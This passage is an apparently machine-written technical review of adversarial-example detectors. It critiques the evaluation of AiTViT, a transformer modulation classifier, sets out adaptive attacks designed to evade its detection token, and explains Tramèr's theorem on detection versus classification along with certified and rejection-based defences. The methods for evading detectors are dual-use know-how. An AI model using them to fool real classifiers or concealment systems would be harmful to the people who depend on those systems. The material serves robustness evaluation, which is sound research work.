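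Other slips in the pseudocode are probably harmless. The pseudocode computes the gradient at the original signal in every step, which would make PGD give the same result as the one-step attack. But the two attacks gave different results, so the program must have updated the gradient. In the BIM pseudocode, the last line of the loop returns only the perturbation instead of adding it to the signal.

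The BIM settings are a more serious weakness. With a step of 0.001 and a limit of 0.0012, the attack covers 83% of the permitted distance in its first step and reaches the limit in its second, after which it can make only coarse adjustments. The PGD and BIM attacks that Wu and colleagues used on image transformers had steps of only about an eighth of the limit.

The accepted manuscript of the journal article resolves none of these points. Zhang and colleagues give the same algorithms and results there, with the same contradiction about the label and no limit on the number of steps.

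### Three closely related attacks

The three attacks in the evaluation are similar, and all follow the same sum of gradients. The rescaling makes the first step of this PGD attack identical to the one-step method. Like BIM, this PGD attack starts from the original signal instead of a random point, and the main difference between the two here is the norm. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* advises against counting PGD and BIM as separate tests because they are nearly identical.

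AiTViT was also trained on PGD, and a defence can adapt to the quirks of the attack used in training. Bamdad, Owfi and Afghah (2025), in *Adaptive Meta-learning-based Adversarial Training for Robust Automatic Modulation Classification*, warn that training a modulation classifier against one attack leaves it defenceless against others. That may overstate the risk from closely related attacks such as the one-step method, against which AiTViT did well. The concern is more serious for attacks that search in a different way, which the evaluation does not include.

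### Claims without a test

The evidence for Protego, the linear probe for image transformers, has a much larger gap. Wu and colleagues write that it "can effectively withstand adaptive attacks" and defends against unseen attacks. But none of the six attacks in their experiments is designed to lower the probe's score, and they describe no experiment that trains the probe on some attacks and tests it on a different one. An adaptive test would be simple to run, because adding the probe's score to the attack's objective takes only a few lines of code.

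No independent test of AiTViT seems to have appeared by December 2026, so the evidence for its robustness still comes from one group and one family of attacks.

*CITADEL* (2026), which presents a detector for radio jamming in industrial networks, includes a more thorough evaluation. It attacks the components separately and together, and compares 10 steps of PGD with 100 to check that the attack ran long enough. Because a one-step attack evaded the system as often as PGD did, the paper concludes that more steps would not reveal stronger attacks. This may be a little too confident. Iterative attacks normally do better than one-step attacks, so equal success is also a reason to check whether the gradients are misleading.

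### Tests that would settle the matter

A new evaluation of AiTViT should start by fixing the false alarm rate. The tester would run thousands of benign signals at every noise level, set the threshold so that the token flags, say, 1% of them, and then measure the miss rate. Repeating this for several thresholds would show how many more attacks are missed when the false alarm rate is lowered. Any comparison with neural rejection should set both methods to the same false alarm rate.

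The attack needs a better way to pursue its two goals. A tester could try many different weights for the two gradients, or use the method of Bryniarski and colleagues, which works only on the goal it has not yet reached. The method has two versions, and neither was always better. With a limit of 0.01, the simpler version defeated a detector based on hidden activations in 83% of cases, while the version that also keeps the two gradients from interfering succeeded in 37%. Against the honeypot detector, with the false alarm rate set at 50%, the simpler version succeeded in about 50% of cases and the other in 93%. A fair test of AiTViT would include both versions and count a signal as missed if either succeeds.

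The attacker should also be able to use a perturbation of any size up to the limit. The simplest change would be to replace the rescaling with the ordinary projection that Zhang and colleagues already give. Another option is Carlini and Wagner's smallest-change attack, which *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift* (2025) describes for the same radio task. With a term for the detector added, this attack would show how much extra power an enemy would need because of the token, which matters most in the military scenario.

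Each attack should run until doubling the number of steps no longer helps, and then start again from many random points. Restarts can strengthen an attack significantly, even against a fairly robust network. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), a CIFAR-10 classifier had 57.2% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD without restarts, and 52.9% with 1,000 random restarts on a subset of 1,000 images.

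Attacks that do not use AiTViT's gradients would help show whether those gradients are misleading. One kind repeatedly changes the signal and keeps the changes that move the network's output toward what the attacker wants. Another reuses perturbations that fooled both outputs of a second, separately trained AiTViT. Both should normally do worse than a good white-box attack. If either did better, the published detection rates would be too high.

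Finally, a tester should add random noise with the same power as the perturbations. A perturbation at 0 dB doubles the unwanted power in a recording, which lowers the effective SNR from 10 to about 7 dB. The token may have learned to detect some of that extra power instead of an attack's pattern. If it also flagged random noise, it would raise false alarms whenever reception got worse, and an attacker might evade it by making the perturbation look like ordinary noise at a slightly lower SNR.

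## Whether detecting an attack is easier than classifying it correctly

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that letting a system reject inputs can at most double the size of the changes it withstands, compared with the best possible classifier. This limits the advantage a detector might seem to have because it only has to notice that something is wrong, while a robust classifier has to recover what the input showed before the attack. The comparison includes classifiers far too slow to run, so the practical meaning of the result is open to argument.

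### Robust error with and without rejection

Let $x$ be a clean input with correct label $y$, and let $d$ be a distance such as the L2 norm of the difference. The robust error of a classifier $f$ is the share of inputs for which at least one permitted change produces a wrong label:

$$R^{\varepsilon}(f)=\Pr\big[\,f(x')\neq y\ \text{ for some } x' \text{ with } d(x,x')\le\varepsilon\,\big].$$

A classifier with a detector has one more possible answer, a rejection, written $\bot$. The robust error with rejection is

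$$R^{\varepsilon}_{\text{rej}}(f)=\Pr\big[\,f(x)\neq y,\ \text{ or } f(x')\notin\{y,\bot\}\ \text{ for some } x' \text{ with } d(x,x')\le\varepsilon\,\big].$$

The system may reject a changed input without penalty, but it has to label the clean one correctly. A detector that flags everything therefore has a robust error of 100%.

### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

Suppose $f$ has robust error $\beta$ with rejection, for changes of size up to $\varepsilon$. Tramèr builds from it a classifier $g$ that never rejects and has robust error of at most $\beta$ for changes up to $\varepsilon/2$. Given an input $z$, $g$ works as follows:

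1. Run $f$ on $z$. If $f$ gives a label, return it.
2. If $f$ rejects $z$, search the points within $\varepsilon/2$ of $z$ for one that $f$ accepts, and return its label.
3. If no such point exists, return a random label.

Suppose $f$ handles a clean input $x$ safely, and an attacker moves $x$ to a point $z$ at most $\varepsilon/2$ away. If $f$ accepts $z$, it must assign the label $y$, because $z$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $x$.

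If $f$ rejects $z$, the search in step 2 must succeed, because $x$ itself lies within $\varepsilon/2$ of $z$ and $f$ accepts it. The search may find some other accepted point $w$ first. By the triangle inequality,

$$d(x,w)\le d(x,z)+d(z,w)\le \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}=\varepsilon .$$

The only label that $f$ gives within $\varepsilon$ of $x$ is $y$, so $w$ has the label $y$ and $g$ is right again. Thus $g$ can fail only on inputs where $f$ was already unsafe, which make up a share $\beta$.

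Error-correcting codes work the same way. If a sender sends each bit three times, a receiver can detect up to two flipped bits in a group of three but correct only one, by choosing the nearest valid group.

Tramèr also proved the reverse. Given a classifier that is robust to changes of $\varepsilon/2$, one can build a detector for changes of $\varepsilon$ by rejecting any input that has a differently labelled point within $\varepsilon/2$. If an attacked input passes this test, it has the same label as the midpoint between it and the original input. The classifier labels that midpoint correctly, because it is within $\varepsilon/2$ of the original, so it labels the attacked input correctly too. The detector lowers clean accuracy because it rejects every clean input on which the classifier is not robust.

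### Why a slow classifier matters

The search in step 2 may be infeasible in practice. If the detector rejects even the slightest change, the original image may be the only point in the region that it accepts. Trying only two values for each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image would mean checking $2^{3072}$ combinations. Gradient methods are faster but can fail to find the original image.

The theorem therefore leaves open the possibility of a fast, robust detector. Anyone who built one would also have a robust classifier without needing more training data, though the classifier might be too slow to use. Tramèr argues that this would still be surprising, because nobody knows how to use extra computing time to make a classifier more robust. Adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, so the failures on new images seem to come from too little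 data rather than too little computation.

This argument is reasonable but not part of the proof. Learning a robust classifier is computationally hard for some artificial tasks, and such a task could have a fast detector but no fast classifier.

### Checking published detectors

The theorem gives a quick test of whether a detector's results are believable. Tramèr applied it to fourteen published detectors by estimating

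$$\text{robust accuracy with rejection}\;\ge\;1-(\text{false alarm rate}+\text{miss rate}+\text{clean error}),$$

and comparing this with the best known classifier at half the perturbation size. For example, Raghuram and colleagues' detector for CIFAR-10 had a clean error of 5%, a miss rate of at most 19% and a false alarm rate of at most 20%, under L2 changes of up to 4.0. These figures imply a classifier that is right on at least 56% of images under changes of up to 2.0. The best classifier Tramèr knew of managed 10%.

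Twelve of the fourteen detectors implied a classifier better than any then known. The two exceptions were those of Roth and colleagues and Jha and colleagues. The table shows both, with four of the others:

| Detector | Dataset | Size limit | Implied robust accuracy at half the limit | Best classifier at half the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse (extra class) | Digits | L-infinity, 0.5 | at least 98% | 94% |
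| Feinman | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Raghuram | CIFAR-10 | L2, 4.0 | at least 56% | 10% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet | L-infinity, 10/255 | at least 76% | 30% |
| Roth | CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
| Jha | ImageNet | L-infinity, 2/255 | at least 30% | 55% |

Most of the developers had tested only attacks that weren't designed to evade the detector, which probably explains most of the inflated figures. Raghuram and colleagues did use an adaptive attack, but it was probably too weak. On digits, they allowed changes larger than the average distance between an image of a digit and the nearest image of a different digit, so a competent attacker could have replaced the first image with the second.

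A detector can pass the test without being robust. Roth and colleagues' detector passed, although Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues had already evaded it completely in 2020. The comparison figures also go out of date as classifiers improve. A CIFAR-10 classifier now has 71% robust accuracy for changes of 8/255, so a detector could reach 71% at 16/255 without implying a more robust classifier than that one.

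The test needs a false alarm rate and a miss rate at the same threshold. It can't be applied to Protego, the linear probe for vision transformers, because Wu and colleagues report only AUC scores.

### What the theorem implies for a radio detector

For radio signals, the factor of two becomes a difference in power. Power is proportional to the square of the L2 norm, so halving the norm changes the power by

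$$10\log_{10}\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{2}\approx -6\ \text{dB}.$$

Therefore, for recordings with the same total power and SNR, if a system that can reject inputs is truly robust at a PNR of 0 dB, then there is a slow classifier that is equally robust at −6 dB. This means a detector can gain at most 6 dB over the best possible classifier. A gain of 6 dB would be useful, because a sender who wants to hide a modulation would need four times as much perturbation power.

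AiTViT missed 32% of PGD attacks at 0 dB. Its false alarm rate is unpublished, so this example assumes that it flags or mislabels 20% of benign signals. If the measured miss rate were accurate, these figures would imply that a classifier exists that correctly labels at least 48% of signals attacked at −6 dB. One could check whether this is plausible by attacking an adversarially trained transformer at −6 dB. If its accuracy fell far below 48%, AiTViT's result at 0 dB would look doubtful.

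The result at −10 dB is easier to believe. With a miss rate of at most 20% and the same assumption about benign signals, it implies at least 60% accuracy at −16 dB. In the ATARD paper, an adversarially trained transformer reached 63.1% at −10 dB, against perturbations with four times as much power. If the two tests are comparable, AiTViT's result at −10 dB doesn't imply better accuracy than the ATARD paper already reported.

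Both calculations treat the measured miss rate as the true one, but it is only a lower bound, because an attack can fail to find a permitted perturbation that would work. If a stronger attack raised the miss rate at 0 dB from 32% to 60%, the implied accuracy at −6 dB would fall from 48% to 20%.

### Certificates

A guarantee requires an upper bound on the damage, which means covering every permitted change at once. Gowal (2019), in *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification*, did this with interval bound propagation. The method replaces each input number by an interval of width $2\varepsilon$ and calculates the range of values that every unit in the network could take. For a linear layer with weights $W$ and biases $b$, intervals with centres $c$ and half-widths $r$ become

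$$c' = Wc+b,\qquad r' = |W|\,r .$$

If the correct class still has the highest score in the worst case, no permitted change can alter the label. The bounds are often too wide because the method treats related quantities as independent. If two units equal the same input, their difference is always zero, but the method gives it a range of $\pm 2\varepsilon$. The certified error is the share of test images for which the check fails, so it can be higher than the true worst-case error but never lower. Gowal reduced the certified error on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from 78.22% to 67.96%.

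*Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (Wong, 2017) points out that a certified classifier can also serve as a detector, by flagging any input for which it cannot certify that every point within $\varepsilon$ of it has the same label. It always flags an attack that changes the label, because the original input lies within $\varepsilon$ of the altered one and has a different label. It also flags some clean inputs.

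Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter (2021), in *Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection*, built rejection into the certificate itself. Their network has an extra class $a$, which means that it abstains. With $z_k$ for the score of class $k$, an image is certified if, for every wrong class $k$,

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \max\big(z_y-z_k,\; z_a-z_k\big)\;\ge\;0 .$$

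At each point in the region, either the correct class or the abstain class must score higher than every wrong class. Which one does can vary from point to point, so the network may correctly label images with small changes and reject those with large ones. The training loss has three parts: the ordinary loss on clean images, the worst-case loss for the correct label, and the worst case of whichever is smaller, the loss for the correct label or the loss for abstaining.

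*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami et al., 2022) adds several abstain classes, because one may not cover every kind of attack. In one example, benign data cluster around 0 on a line and attacks cluster around −10 and 10. A linear detector with one abstain class can cut off the attacks on only one side and has an error of 34%. With two abstain classes, the error is below 10%.

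In practice the extra classes tended to become copies of one another, and a small network with ten extra classes did worse than one with a single extra class. Penalizing the network for leaving classes unused fixed this. The table gives error rates on CIFAR-10 in percent. IBP stands for interval bound propagation, and IBP-CROWN adds tighter linear bounds.

| Training method | Clean error, 8/255 | Certified error, 8/255 | Clean error, 16/255 | Certified error, 16/255 |
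|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, no rejection | 50.51 | 68.44 | 68.97 | 78.12 |
| IBP-CROWN, no rejection | 54.02 | 66.94 | 66.06 | 76.80 |
| One abstain class | 55.60 | 63.63 | 66.37 | 67.92 |
| Several abstain classes | 56.72 | 61.45 | 66.25 | 64.57 |

Rejection helps more with large changes, as one would expect if large changes are harder to classify but easier to detect. All these networks offer a guarantee, but they mislabel or reject at least half of the clean images.

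In the last row, the certified error at 16/255 is lower than the clean error because the certificate counts a rejection as safe even when the image is clean. Tramèr's definition counts rejecting a clean image as an error, so under that definition the robust error at 16/255 can't be below 66.25%.

Baharlouei and colleagues also checked their networks with a tighter method, which lowered the two certified errors in the last row to 57.55% and 62.81%. The first figure is hard to reconcile with their PGD attack at 8/255, which succeeded on 60.29% of images, because a valid certified error is an upper bound on any attack's success rate. The published clean errors differ slightly, so the 57.55% and 60.29% may come from different networks, but 61.45% is the safer number to use.

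The certified results agree well with the theorem. Tramèr found that the best certified classifier had 39% robust accuracy at 4/255, while the network with one abstain class had 37% at 8/255. With both limits doubled, the figures were 33% and 32%. The agreement could be partly a coincidence, because a slow method could certify many more images than current fast ones do.

### Learning when to reject

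Other defences learn when to reject without a certificate, and their developers tested them with attacks aimed at the rejection rule.

In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) trained a network to become less confident as a perturbation grows, and rejected inputs with low confidence. Under attacks that maximised confidence in a wrong class, its robust error on CIFAR-10 was 68.4%, slightly worse than with ordinary adversarial training. Against L2 attacks, which neither network had seen in training, its error was 52.2%, compared with about 98% for ordinary adversarial training.

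Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, came closest to a built-in detector. They added a small head to the classifier's features that estimates how much probability the network gives to the true label. With the threshold set to reject 5% of correctly classified images, accuracy on the accepted images under PGD was 58.2%, compared with 57.3% when rejection was based on the network's ordinary confidence. Fooling both outputs took L2 changes almost four times as large as fooling the classifier alone, but an attack counted as successful only if its trust score was higher than that of half the training images, a much higher score than it would need to avoid rejection.

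*Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) uses a fast approximation of Tramèr's reverse construction. The system runs ten steps of PGD on each CIFAR-10 image and rejects the image if a small change alters its label. It needs no trained detector, but each input takes many times as much computation as classification alone.

They also objected that the usual definition of robust error doesn't penalize a system for rejecting harmless, barely changed inputs. A self-driving car that rejects a slightly altered speed limit sign may need a person to step in. They therefore also measured the error while counting it as a failure to reject an input changed by less than 5% of the maximum allowed change. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 under adaptive attacks, in percent, with each system set to reject about 5% of correctly classified clean images.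 TRADES is a variant of adversarial training.

| System | Robust error, 8/255 | The same, with small rejections counted as errors | Robust error, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, rejecting low confidence | 50.0 | 50.0 | 84.9 |
| Stutz | 72.3 | 100.0 | 91.2 |
| Pang | 51.2 | 51.3 | 88.7 |
| Abstain class (Sheikholeslami) | 53.3 | 53.3 | 90.5 |
| TRADES with Chen's consistency check | 42.9 | 42.9 | 78.1 |

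For every test image, the attack could make Stutz and colleagues' network either give a wrong label or reject a slightly changed image. Pang and colleagues' learned head did slightly worse than rejecting low-confidence inputs. The consistency check did improve results, by about seven points. It also passes Tramèr's test easily, because its 57.1% robust accuracy at 8/255 implies a classifier with the same accuracy at 4/255, well below the 79% already achieved in 2021.

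The improvement at 16/255 is well below what the reverse construction could achieve in theory. A classifier with close to 50% robust accuracy at 8/255 should give a slow detector with the same accuracy at 16/255, but the consistency check reached only 21.9%. This is probably because Chen and colleagues searched only about 1.4/255 around each image. Searching the full 8/255 would have rejected about half of the clean images.

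### Certificates for transformers

None of these certificates covers a transformer with a built-in detector. The deep network that Baharlouei and colleagues tested has four convolutional and two fully connected layers, and their method assumes simple activation functions.

For a detection token, the condition to certify would look much the same. With $m$ for the classifier's margin and $s$ for the detector's score, which is positive when it flags the input, it would be

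$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \max\big(m(x+\delta),\, s(x+\delta)\big) > 0 ,$$

and the clean signal would also have to get the right label without a flag. The difficulty lies in calculating the bounds. Self-attention multiplies queries by keys, and both depend on the input. If a query value and a key value each lie between 0.9 and 1.1, their product can be anywhere from 0.81 to 1.21, a range twice as wide. The softmax and the multiplication by the values can widen the range further, and this happens again in every layer.

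AiTViT would be a fairly manageable first case, because it has only four layers and takes 256 numbers as input. It would probably need retraining with the certificate in its loss, since bounds calculated for an ordinary network are usually too loose to certify much. Retraining is a bigger obstacle for a probe on a large language model, because the probe's main advantage is that the model's weights stay fixed.
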